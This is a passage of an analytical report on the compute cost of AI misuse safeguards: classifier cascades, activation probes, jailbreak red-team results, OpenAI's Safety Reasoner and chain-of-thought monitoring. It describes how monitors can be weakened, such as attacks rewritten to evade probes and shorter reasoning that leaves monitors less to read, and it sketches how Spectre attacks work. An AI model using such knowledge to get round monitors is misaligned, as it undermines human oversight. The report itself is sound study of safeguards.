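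The second change was a cascade. A small classifier, about one third as expensive as the large one, screened every exchange and passed about 10 percent of them to the large one. The cost of a cascade is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of running each classifier on all traffic, and $f$ is the fraction that reaches the second. If the large classifier costs 1 unit, the cascade costs

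$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.433$$

The small classifier contributes 0.333 to that total, or 77 percent of it, which matches the share in the paper. Most of the compute therefore went to screening harmless conversations, even though the small classifier uses less compute per run than the larger model.

By the same arithmetic, a cascade should cost a little less than half as much as running the large classifier on everything. The researchers reported a much larger saving, a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. They attributed a factor of 3 to an updated version of the large classifier, which shows how much they gained from newer models and more efficient software. (Multiplying that by the cascade's 2.3 gives 6.9 instead of 5.4, but the inputs are rounded.)

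The third change removed most of the remaining cost by replacing the small classifier with a probe. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model would normally use and discard. A linear probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability of harm. The main model has already computed $\psi_t$, so the probe adds only the multiplication and addition. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion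 operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

A probe that reacts to every token could block a harmless reply because of one odd word, so the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time during training. Their labels described whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. They therefore gave the most weight in training to the parts of the text that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, which avoided penalising it for scoring an innocent opening as harmless.

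In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of them to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and in tests on recorded jailbreaks the pair did better than either alone. Saving compute didn't require giving up protection here, because the probe, which uses less compute, had access to information that the classifier lacked.

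### Costs, refusals and test results

The table shows the paper's results for each design, with the previous generation's compute use set at 100 and refusal rates converted from percentages to refusals per million requests.

| Design | Relative compute | Refusals per million requests | Serious weaknesses found | Test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 730 | 13 | 695,000 |
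| Exchange classifier | 150 | 380 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 360 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 500 | 1 | 198,000 |

The last figure for compute is consistent with the cascade's figures. The cascade's large classifier accounted for 23 percent of 27.8, or 6.4, while reading 10 percent of traffic. If it read 5.5 percent, it would account for about 3.5, so the probe would account for almost none of the total.

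The final design did worse than the cascade on refusals. It refused 500 requests per million, 140 more than the cascade, an increase of 39 percent. The figure of 500 comes from a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system evaluated real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without controlling the replies. Engineers therefore knew the refusal rate before it affected any customers.

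Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the new refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38 percent. The drop is only 32 percent when measured against the previous-generation system in the table, which refused 0.073 percent. The researchers had set that system's threshold to refuse few harmless requests, so much of the improvement since 2025 may have come from tuning instead of the new design.

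The evidence on protection is weaker than the evidence on compute use because it rests on very few events. Testers tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The paper counts a weakness as serious if the method worked on more than five. Testers found one such weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts, a rate of 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.009 for the cascade and 0.019 for the previous generation.

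The result is hardly any evidence that the probe made the system safer than the cascade. If the final system were no better than the cascade, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, and testers would find one or none about 48 percent of the time. The evidence of improvement over the previous generation is stronger, because at that system's rate testers would find 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time.

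These calculations treat every attempt as independent, which is generous, since one tester may try thousands of variations on the same idea. The questions and the rewards for testers also changed between some of the trials. Results also depend on who is testing. Nobody in the reward programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the cascade, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

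Anthropic therefore knows the compute cost of its safeguard to within a few percent, but knows only very roughly how much protection it provides. This is a milder version of the imbalance between recorded costs and recorded benefits, because Anthropic did measure the benefit, with more than 1,700 hours of testing for the final system alone, and published it beside the cost. Few product teams could afford that much testing.

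### How 3.5 becomes about 1 percent

Anthropic's summary gives the overhead of the final system as roughly 1 percent, while the paper gives 3.5. The two numbers are percentages of different things. The 3.5 is a percentage of the previous generation's cost, and the 1 percent is a percentage of the compute needed to answer users. If the previous generation added 23.7 percent, the new system should add

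$$0.035 \times 23.7\% \approx 0.83\%$$

which rounds to 1 percent. For a provider that spends $100 million a year on answering users, the cost of checking would fall from $23.7 million to about $1 million. That would take it from well above to well below the 10 percent overhead that security researchers often treat as the limit for widespread adoption of a software defence.

The match is only approximate because the previous-generation system in the 2026 paper is a later implementation than the one whose overhead Anthropic measured in 2025, and the main model also changed. Anthropic's 1 percent figure is for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, but the company ran the month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an answer from Sonnet used a third as much compute as one from Opus, the same separate classifier would add about 3 percent.

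*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested another defence, a harm detector, on models that process both images and text. The detector added 17.6 percent to the response time of a model with 2 billion parameters and 9.4 percent to that of a model with 30 billion. As a percentage, the overhead looked smaller on the larger model, but the actual delay rose from 0.13 to 0.27 seconds.

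### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

OpenAI's main figure comes from its October 2025 announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable safety classifiers based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI wrote that safety reasoning had used as much as 16 percent of total compute in some recent launches.

Safety Reasoner reads a written policy along with the text or image it has to judge, works through how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. OpenAI trained it by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. Because the policy is part of the input, OpenAI can change the rules without training a new classifier. But reasoning about each case takes time and compute.

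OpenAI says it often launches a new model with strict policies, uses a lot of compute to apply them, and then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. A company could also relax a check because it was expensive, and the two changes would look alike from outside. OpenAI does not say whether the 16 percent later fell, or by how much.

To save compute when checking for biology and self-harm content, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers before Safety Reasoner. It sets them to catch as much relevant content as possible, so they also send some harmless content to Safety Reasoner. Some other checks run after the user has begun to see the reply, but OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to block unsafe images and unsafe videos from Sora 2, its video generator, in real time.

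A check that uses more compute isn't always better. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform a model that reasoned directly from a policy. A team could therefore improve its protection and use less compute by replacing a reasoning check with a trained classifier, provided the risk was stable enough to justify collecting the examples.

### Putting the figures on the same basis

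OpenAI's 16 percent looks about a third lower than Anthropic's original 23.7 percent, but the companies divided by different amounts. OpenAI gave a share of total compute, while Anthropic gave a safety overhead. A share $s$ converts to an overhead $o$ as follows:

$$o = \frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{0.16}{0.84} \approx 19\%$$

| System | Published figure | Safety overhead | Share of total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
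| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 23.7 percent | 23.7 percent | 19.2 percent |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | About 1 percent | About 1 percent | About 1 percent |
| Safety Reasoner, highest in recent launches | 16 percent of the total | 19.0 percent | 16 percent |

On the same basis, OpenAI's highest figure is about a fifth lower than Anthropic's old one, not a third. But Anthropic's classifiers cover a few kinds of weapon, while OpenAI's Safety Reasoner applies many policies to text, images and video. OpenAI's figure is also a peak from some launches, and it covers only safety reasoning, so it may leave out the small classifiers that run first. The table therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's current safeguards use a nineteenth as much compute as OpenAI's.

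Other researchers measure overhead in time instead of compute. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a "computational overhead" of 28.4 percent for a set of security components, which added 88 milliseconds to the 310 that a 13-billion-parameter model needed. Content moderation took 28 milliseconds and logging took 3. Converting such figures into either column of the table requires knowing what hardware each component used.

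Refusal rates are also hard to compare. Interconnects quotes an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95 percent of sessions with Claude Fable 5 involved no fallback to a weaker model, so fewer than 5 percent had at least one. The 0.05 percent in the 2026 paper is a share of requests, not sessions. If each session had 20 requests, and each request had an equal and independent chance of being blocked, 5 percent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 percent of requests. That is still about five times the rate in the paper, but Fable's classifiers also cover cybersecurity and other subjects.

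### Probes at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions about probes at about the same time. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They note that checking every interaction with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of running the first. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as checks by a language model.

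They also built a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast general-purpose model. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. If checking everything with Flash doubled the cost of a product, the cascade would add about 2 percent, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

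In one version, the cascade sent 8 percent of requests to Flash. If all requests cost the same to check, the Flash checks alone would cost about a twelfth as much as checking everything, not a fiftieth. Both figures can be right if they describe different settings, or if the requests that reach Flash are shorter than average. Length matters a great deal because some of the test requests contained more than 900,000 tokens.

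The selected probe uses little compute, but it has a weakness that its overall score only partly reflects. Its weighted error was 2.64 percent, compared with 2.04 percent for Flash. On attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, however, the probe missed 42 percent and Flash missed 21 percent. The probe did better on jailbreaks already in circulation, missing 2.4 percent compared with Flash's 8.7 percent.

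A check can miss so many attacks and still score well because Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times worse than a missed attack. They chose this weighting because real attacks are very rare, so a check that often flagged ordinary requests would trouble many more people than it protected. That is reasonable for a product with huge numbers of harmless users, but a company worried about one catastrophic attack might choose different weights and prefer a different check.

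Google has put probes based on this work into live versions of Gemini. The published figures only compare the compute used by different kinds of checks, so they don't show how much compute safeguards add to running Gemini.

Customers of these companies can't easily get the same saving, because a probe needs the main model's activations, which providers normally don't share. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found that a probe took 26 milliseconds when it had to process the text by itself, compared with 4 when it shared the main model's work. A customer that wants its own check still has to pay for a separate classifier, so it has more reason to remove the check than a provider whose checks have become cheap.

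### The monitorability tax

Some safety costs never appear as a check. A monitor can read a reasoning model's intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, for signs of deception or cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. OpenAI measured it with 13 evaluations and found that reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and answers.

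Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. OpenAI also trained models of different sizes and compared them at the same level of ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor because more of its thinking appeared in the text. However, the smaller model used more compute to reach the same result.

OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for the small loss of ability when a company picks the smaller model but holds compute constant. Both resemble Leike's performance tax. OpenAI expects that accepting the tax may become necessary as models take on more dangerous work. Its comparison leaves out how long users would wait, so the full tax could be higher for a product where speed matters.

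In a company's accounts, the tax would appear as a larger bill for the main model's tokens. An engineer looking for savings could replace the small model with a large one that reasons less, is equally capable and costs less. Every monitor would keep running and its span would still appear in the traces, but it would have less reasoning to read. The company would have weakened a safeguard without changing the monitors themselves, and neither finance staff nor engineers would have a record of the loss.

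A similar effect could begin during training. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, explains that limiting the length of a model's reasoning gives the model an incentive to compress it. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability mostly rose and fell with the number of reasoning tokens, and it did not decline much overall. The researchers caution that they studied only two runs and that the effect of larger ones is unknown. A developer who shortens reasoning to save money should therefore test whether monitors still work.

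OpenAI has taken a step that would make such a loss visible. In 2026, it said it would report monitorability results in the system cards of its future frontier reasoning models, for as long as the method remains an important part of its safety strategy. It also added results to the cards of several earlier models. It is unusual for a company to commit to publishing measurements of a safeguard's benefit. If a later model scored worse, outsiders could ask whether a design that uses less compute was the reason.

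OpenAI also tested a monitor that sends a model a follow-up question about its behaviour after it has answered, then analyses the reasoning the model generates in response. In early results, this improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned briefly at first. The extra tokens would be needed only for suspicious cases, instead of for every request.

### Removal or redesign

Measuring how much compute its safeguard classifiers used led Anthropic to redesign them. The published accounts don't describe any period in which the company dropped the classifiers to save compute. The first change in the redesign increased their compute use, but the researchers then reduced it to well below the original level.

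Cost directly shaped an intermediate study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues started from the observation that using the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen traffic for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25 percent to the cost. A classifier they made by retraining only the main model's last layer, at an illustrative overhead of 4.25 percent, performed slightly better than a separate classifier with an overhead of about 25 percent. A probe, at an illustrative 0.1 percent, performed about as well as a separate classifier with an overhead of 2 percent. They had not yet tested either method against people trying to defeat it, though the 2026 paper later did this for probes.

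This outcome is to be expected when a company can see how much compute a check uses but isn't free to remove it. Anthropic had imposed that constraint on itself. It said, in a statement quoted by Kramár and colleagues, that it was "unable to rule out the need" for its stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company without such a commitment could have taken the same 23.7 percent as a reason to drop the check. It might also have lacked the researchers to find an alternative, or access to the model's activations.

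Researchers outside the large companies also encourage developers to choose safeguards by cost. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measured how many tokens different defences add and found that those producing more output also used more time and energy. It recommends treating cost as a "first-class deployment criterion" and preferring defences that use fewer tokens. This advice is sensible when two defences protect equally well. But some expensive defences do improve safety, as the paper notes, and a team that chose defences only by token use would lose those gains.

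Published cases probably overstate how often measurement leads to redesign, because a laboratory has more reason to write a paper about cutting a safeguard's compute by a factor of 40 than about switching a safeguard off. The Anthropic case shows that redesign can save almost all of the compute a safeguard uses, but not how often companies choose redesign over removal.

Gaps in the published figures make it hard for outsiders to detect when a company removes a safeguard. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues withheld the compute figures for their methods "for commercial reasons" and used illustrative ones, because the real figures would have revealed details of the main model's design. Anthropic's later paper avoids this problem by reporting compute relative to its previous system. OpenAI gave a maximum for an unspecified number of launches. None of these figures is part of a regular series that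 uses the same measure for every model, so readers cannot use them to tell whether a company has begun to use less compute for safety.

Such a series would still be ambiguous without data on how well the safeguards work. A fall from 24 percent to 1 percent could mean that a company dropped most of its checks or that it developed a better one. Anthropic's test results show that its fall was mostly due to a better check. If OpenAI published the compute it used for safety reasoning before and after adjusting a policy, it would also need to report how much harmful content each version caught.

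### The pause on new releases

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", in an essay quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

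The essay also announced a separate decision to delay training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Johnson's article instead describes the six weeks as a delay to a release. Of the two decisions, only the pause on releases depended on the misuse classifiers.

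The pause is evidence against the argument that teams sacrifice safeguards to protect the figures they record. An unreleased model earns no revenue from the public, and that loss is far easier to measure than the harm the classifiers might prevent. In Leike's terms, Anthropic accepted a time-to-deployment tax. Amodei called the delays "costly", and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead to follow its mission.

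There are reasons to give the case limited weight. The account comes from the company's chief executive, in an essay that also argues for legislation, and it puts no figure on the lost revenue. The pause also may not have hurt the company's owners much. Anthropic had been publicly listed for only eleven days, and its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Many things move a share price, but a company that investors and customers reward for visible caution has less reason to economise on the safeguards they hear about than on a monitor that nobody outside knows exists.

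Amodei also does not specify what was wrong with the classifiers. They may have missed too many attacks, in which case Anthropic gave up sales to improve protection. Or they may have blocked too many harmless requests, as Fable 5's did at launch, in which case the pause also served customers and an ordinary commercial company might have done the same. Anthropic could clarify this when it resumes releases by publishing, for both the old and new classifiers, the share of attacks caught, the share of harmless requests blocked, and the compute used.

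## What developers say about dropping safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on their safeguards, but few other companies do. Evidence about the rest comes mainly from vendors' websites and surveys of developers, and very little of it is about safeguards that a team has removed.

### What vendors claim

Some companies that sell safety checks warn that slow ones don't last. According to Sphere Partners' *Guardrails That Do Not Cost You Latency*, a check that noticeably delays every response will be dropped by "an engineer under pressure to make the product feel fast". Sphere Partners says that if a check adds half a second, engineers exempt the parts of the product where speed matters, and soon they exempt most of it. It gives no figures, cases or sources for this. It sells checks that match text against fixed patterns, which are faster than checks that use a model.

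Signity Solutions' *AI Guardrails* gives a different reason, saying that teams most often disable their checks quietly because the checks block legitimate questions. In its account, a team starts blocking on the first day, users complain, and within weeks someone disables the check, although the audit trail still lists the product as protected. Signity sells safeguard design and installation services, and it has no data on removals either. Alice, another vendor, has published tests, but they measure the speed of its own product, not what customers do with slow safeguards.

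*The Guardrail Tax* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, estimates that a well-designed set of checks costs less than a couple of percent of spending on the main model. It describes delay as a bigger problem and false positives as often the biggest. These are one engineer's judgments. By the post's rough figures, pattern matching, which is fast, catches 60 to 70 percent of attempts to trick a model, while a trained classifier catches 89 to 94 percent. A team that switched from the classifier to pattern matching might keep its check for longer but miss 30 to 40 attacks in 100 instead of 6 to 11.

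### Whether cost and delay worry developers

To support the vendors' claim, a survey would have to show that a team had a safeguard, worried about cost or delay, and removed the safeguard for that reason. The surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly cover worries about cost and delay, or which safeguards companies have.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* is based on 1,340 responses to a public survey in late 2025. About a third of respondents chose quality as the biggest barrier to putting agents into live use, and 20 percent chose latency. Fewer chose cost than in previous years. Among respondents at companies with at least 2,000 employees, security came second at 24.9 percent, ahead of latency. Engineers at those companies may therefore feel more pressure to add protection than to speed up the product.

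Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) covers 95 people whose companies had agents in live use. Cost was the top concern for small deployments, while latency and reliability were the main concerns for agents with heavy traffic. If teams drop safeguards for these reasons, those with small deployments should tend to drop checks that are billed separately, and those with heavy traffic should tend to drop slow ones. But neither survey reports how much of the cost or delay came from safeguards.

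*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an academic study, surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on 86 systems in production or pilot use. It asked how problematic a system's actual latency was compared with its target. For 14.8 percent, latency was serious enough to prevent deployment or become the top priority after deployment, and for 59.3 percent it was a marginal problem. Those percentages match 4 and 16 answers out of 27, so one more such answer among the 27 would have raised the first figure by almost four percentage points.

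In 66 percent of 53 answers, these agents could take minutes or longer to return a result. A 100-millisecond check would add less than 0.2 percent to a one-minute task. Only 5 of the 20 teams the researchers interviewed needed real-time responses, including the makers of voice agents. Teams also considered the cost of running a model negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers whose time it saved. The vendors' claim is therefore more plausible for chat and voice products than for agents that work in the background.

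Pressure for speed can even increase oversight. Pan and colleagues found that 68 percent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and teams they interviewed cited latency as one reason for limiting the number of steps.

### Which safeguards companies have

The investment firm Georgian and the research company NewtonX surveyed 252 technical decision makers at business software companies in March and April 2026. They asked which AI guardrails each organisation "currently" had in place. Georgian's *The Governance Gap* (2026) reports that 75 percent named human approval, 46 percent monitoring and audit logs, and 29 percent rules that software enforces automatically. Six percent said they had none.

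Human approval is usually the slowest of these safeguards, yet it was the most common. This counts against the idea that only fast checks survive, although companies may require approval for just a few risky actions. The answers also don't reveal removals, because a company that dropped its monitor would answer the same way as one that never had one.

Cleanlab found that 42 percent of regulated companies planned to add features such as approvals and reviews, compared with 16 percent of unregulated ones. This fits the view that outside obligations protect safeguards, although these were only plans. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of people who defend companies against cyberattacks, found that nearly all participants suggested having models consult reference documents to reduce errors, but only one reported doing so. Others recommended running models on a company's own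 computers to prevent leaks, but used commercial cloud models themselves. Opinions about safeguards are therefore a poor guide to which ones people use, and many safeguards may be missing because nobody ever installed them.

Researchers can look for dropped safeguards in public documents instead of asking developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found no documented guardrails for 9 of them. Some of those nine may have undocumented guardrails, and documented guardrails may be switched off. Still, comparing successive editions of such an index could show when a company stops mentioning a safeguard.

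### Surveys that appear to measure removal

Sinch (2026), which sells customer communications software, asked companies whether they had ever rolled back or shut down a deployed AI agent "due to a governance failure". About 31 percent said they had because of leaked data, 21 percent because of false statements or risk to the brand, and 17 percent because they couldn't audit the agent. UC Today's *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents* reports that Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision makers in ten countries.

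These companies removed the agent rather than the safeguard, and many presumably did so because their safeguards were too weak, which is almost the opposite of the vendors' claim. The question also specifies the cause, so the answers would exclude agents that companies shut down because checks made them too slow.

Sinch also reports that 84 percent of AI engineering teams spend at least half their time on safety infrastructure, which it calls the "guardrail tax". If a team has five engineers who earn $150,000 each, half their time costs $375,000 a year, nearly four times as much as an $8,000-a-month classifier. Staff time may be the largest cost of a safeguard, but it doesn't appear in the cloud bill or in traces. A team can save that time if it stops maintaining a check but leaves it switched on.

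*AI speeds software delivery but widens control gap* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey of 767 senior engineering and operations professionals by the release-software company LaunchDarkly. Over six months, 40 percent of teams had knowingly shipped risky changes once or twice, and 42 percent had done so several times. Only 9 percent had consistently avoided it. Eighty-one percent attributed the risky releases to deadline pressure.

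In this survey, "guardrails" are tools for releasing software gradually, watching for faults and reversing changes, so a team could release a risky change while all its AI safety checks kept running. The survey also counts teams rather than releases, so a team that knowingly took a risk with one of its 120 releases counts toward the 40 percent. The survey is decent evidence that deadlines lead engineers to accept risks they recognise, but it doesn't measure how many AI safeguards teams removed.

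Deadlines may stop teams from adding safeguards more often than they make teams remove them. *New Monte Carlo Research* (Sekuj, 2026) describes a survey of 260 builders and leaders, which found that two-thirds of organisations release agents before they are ready to support them. If a team in one of these organisations skips a check to meet its launch date, it has no check to remove later, and its accounts show no saving.

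### False positives as a rival explanation

False positives can cost more than the compute a check uses. Suppose, for illustration, that a product handles a million harmless requests a month at one cent each, and a check adds 2 percent, or $200, to that $10,000 bill. If the check wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the requests, that makes 5,000 refusals. If 2 percent of those lead to a help desk call at $6 each, the calls cost $600, three times as much as the check, before counting customers who leave. That cost comes out of the help desk's budget, so a team could drop the check because of complaints without looking at a cloud bill.

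Using several checks multiplies the problem. PremAI's *Production LLM Guardrails* calculates that five checks with 90 percent accuracy would flag 41 percent of legitimate requests:

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

PremAI's figure assumes that each of the five checks wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless requests and that their mistakes are unrelated. If all five made the same mistakes, together they would wrongly flag only 10 percent. If each wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand, together they would flag at most about 0.5 percent. The figure therefore illustrates the risk of using poor checks and is not an estimate for typical products.

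Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) reported a related trade-off in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*. They compared commercial checks from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and others, and concluded that stronger security often makes a system less usable. They work for Enkrypt AI, and their comparison included the company's own check.

Cost and false positives are also hard to separate because one can lead to the other. *FreoStream* (2026) explains that checks that wait for a full reply add substantial delay, while those that judge text as it arrives lack context and often block sensitive but harmless material. A team might choose the second kind for speed and later drop it because of false positives. A survey would record false positives as the reason, even though the need for speed had led to them. In the live system described in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), the operator rejects requests that exceed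 the check's length limit, so none of them get through unchecked. Rejecting them also protects response times and saves processor time, but some are presumably harmless, so the operator is accepting false positives to save compute.

How a team weakens a check may be better evidence of its motive than the reason the team gives, because each problem has a different easy fix.

| Main problem | Easiest way to relieve it | What remains |
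|---|---|---|
| Compute cost | Check fewer requests, or stop running the check | Partial protection, or none |
| Delay | Check the text after the user sees it | A late warning |
| False positives | Record suspicious requests without blocking them | A record, but no barrier |
| Deadline | Launch without the check | No protection until someone adds it |

A check that records suspicious requests without blocking them uses as much compute as one that blocks them, so a team that switches to recording only probably isn't trying to save money. Saving money is probably the motive when a team deletes a check that has few false positives and doesn't affect latency. The developers who recommended Azure's asynchronous filter to one another were choosing a fix for delay. Their forum posts are closer to direct evidence of teams weakening a safeguard than any of these surveys.

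### Who paid for the surveys and who answered

Most of the surveys come from companies that sell a remedy for the problems the surveys report. TrueFoundry's *5 Production Truths Enterprise AI Leaders Learned the Hard Way* (2026), based on more than 200 respondents, advertises "No Vendor Bias", but it labels the same figure, 61 percent, both as the share of companies with spending controls and as the share with no spending caps.

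| Sponsor | What it sells | A finding that favours its product |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Tools for tracing and evaluating agents | 89 percent have observability, but only 52 percent run tests before release |
| Cleanlab | Tools for making AI more reliable | Fewer than a third of teams are satisfied with observability and guardrails |
| LaunchDarkly | Software for controlling releases | Its users are 2.2 times as likely to combine daily releases with few incidents |
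| TrueFoundry | Software for managing AI models and agents | 76 percent lack fully unified logs |

A sponsor's interest affects which questions the survey includes and which results lead the report, though it doesn't make a finding false. For example, Cleanlab attributes the low satisfaction to observability and guardrails in its summary, but to observability and evaluations in the body of its report.

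The choice of respondents matters at least as much. Of Cleanlab's initial 1,837 respondents, 95 (5 percent) had agents in live use. The figure was 57 percent in LangChain's survey a few months later and 95 percent in TrueFoundry's. Adoption can't have grown that fast, so the surveys must have reached very different groups or defined agents differently, and none of these percentages can represent developers in general.

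Respondents may also misjudge their own safeguards. Harness' *The State of Agent DLC 2026* (2026) found that organisations' confidence in their control of agents was about 75% in areas including testing, security and cost, but that in most areas they lacked the controls to justify it. A manager may not know that an engineer disabled a check, and the engineer has good reason not to mention it. Self-reports probably understate how often safeguards are removed, while vendors of fast checks benefit from exaggerating it.

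Pan and colleagues published all 47 of their survey questions, and none is about whether a team removed a safeguard. Interviews could reveal details that a questionnaire misses, but academic interviewers have mostly studied other topics. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), for instance, uses interviews with 19 practitioners to study how teams evaluate AI products.

### A study that could settle the question

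The best evidence would come from comparing the history of changes to each product's settings with the cost reports its team received. Researchers would start with every product that had a safeguard on a given date, which would give them the total that the surveys lack. They would then look for deleted safeguards and for less obvious changes, such as checking fewer requests, shortening a timeout or choosing a smaller model.

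The most important date is when a team first sees the safeguard's cost as a separate figure. If a company starts giving teams this figure in different months, researchers can compare teams that have it with teams still waiting. Comparing the whole company before and after could mislead, because managers may introduce cost reports during budget cuts that would have led teams to remove safeguards anyway.

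Random assignment would be better still. Suppose 400 teams each run one safeguard, and a random half begin to see its cost. After a year, 24 teams in that half have weakened their safeguard, compared with 12 in the other half. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 4 percent of the time. With 40 teams in each half and similar rates, the counts would be about 5 and 2, a difference chance could easily explain. A single company would rarely have enough teams, so several companies might have to pool their data.

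Researchers would also need to know each check's latency and false positive rate, the team's release deadlines, and whether another safeguard replaced the check. Otherwise they could mistake a switch to a better check for a removal. They should run the same test attacks on each product before and after the change to see whether protection fell.

Observability companies already hold some of the necessary data. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on records of language model use from more than a thousand customers. Researchers could use such records to see when a check's spans stop appearing, if the customer labelled those spans. But a span can also disappear because an engineer renamed it or moved the check to another system, so researchers would have to compare the traces with the configuration history or ask the team.

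A survey could estimate how many developers have removed safeguards without requiring any of them to admit it. In a list experiment, half the respondents see four ordinary engineering actions and report only how many they have taken. The other half see the same four plus "switched off a safety check to save money or time". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20 percent of respondents have switched off a check for that reason.

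## Processor security fixes switched off for speed

Few companies publish the history of their safeguards' settings, but the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, debate theirs on public mailing lists. Since 2018 they have weakened several fixes for processor security flaws because the fixes slowed computers down, and they gave their reasons in writing. These fixes bear on AI safeguards only by analogy.

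### How Spectre and Meltdown work

A processor is much faster than the memory that supplies its data. Instead of waiting, it predicts what a program will do next and starts the work early, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. However, any data it loaded stays in the cache, a small store of recently used data, and a program can work out what is there by timing each read.

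In 2018 researchers published two kinds of attack that exploit this, Spectre and Meltdown. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) describes a Spectre attack on a program that checks whether a number is within the length of a list before looking up that entry. The attacker sends many valid numbers, so that the processor starts to predict that the check will pass, and then sends a number far beyond the end of the list. While the processor waits for the list's length, it reads whatever is at that position in memory, perhaps one character of a password. It then uses that value to choose which part of a second list to load. The processor soon discards this work, but if part 83 of the second list now loads faster than the others, the attacker knows that the secret value was 83.

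Meltdown lets a program read memory that belongs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has access to everything on the computer. Affected processors fetch the data before they finish checking whether the program is allowed to see it.

Both attacks require the attacker's code to run on the same machine as the victim's. That happens when a browser runs a web page's scripts, or when a cloud company puts two customers on one server. A computer that runs only trusted programs is at much less risk.

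The fixes slow computers because they block these shortcuts or clean up after them. With the Meltdown fix, the kernel and ordinary programs use separate maps of memory, and the processor must switch between them whenever a program calls the kernel. A fix for Spectre's second variant, which exploits the processor's guesses about where a program will jump next, replaces many of those jumps with instructions that prevent the guessing.

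### What the fixes cost

Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations*, timed basic kernel operations on 36 versions of Linux. Entering and leaving the kernel took fewer than 100 processor cycles before the Meltdown fix and at least 400 to 500 with it. The fix slowed their tests by 22 percent on average. The fix for Spectre's second variant slowed three operations that wait for network activity by an average of 66 percent.

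Whole programs slow down less, because they spend only part of their time in the kernel. Ren and colleagues found that Redis, a database, spent 41 percent of its time there, while Spark, which processes large datasets, spent 3 percent. If everything in the kernel took 22 percent longer, Redis would take about 9 percent longer and Spark less than 1 percent.

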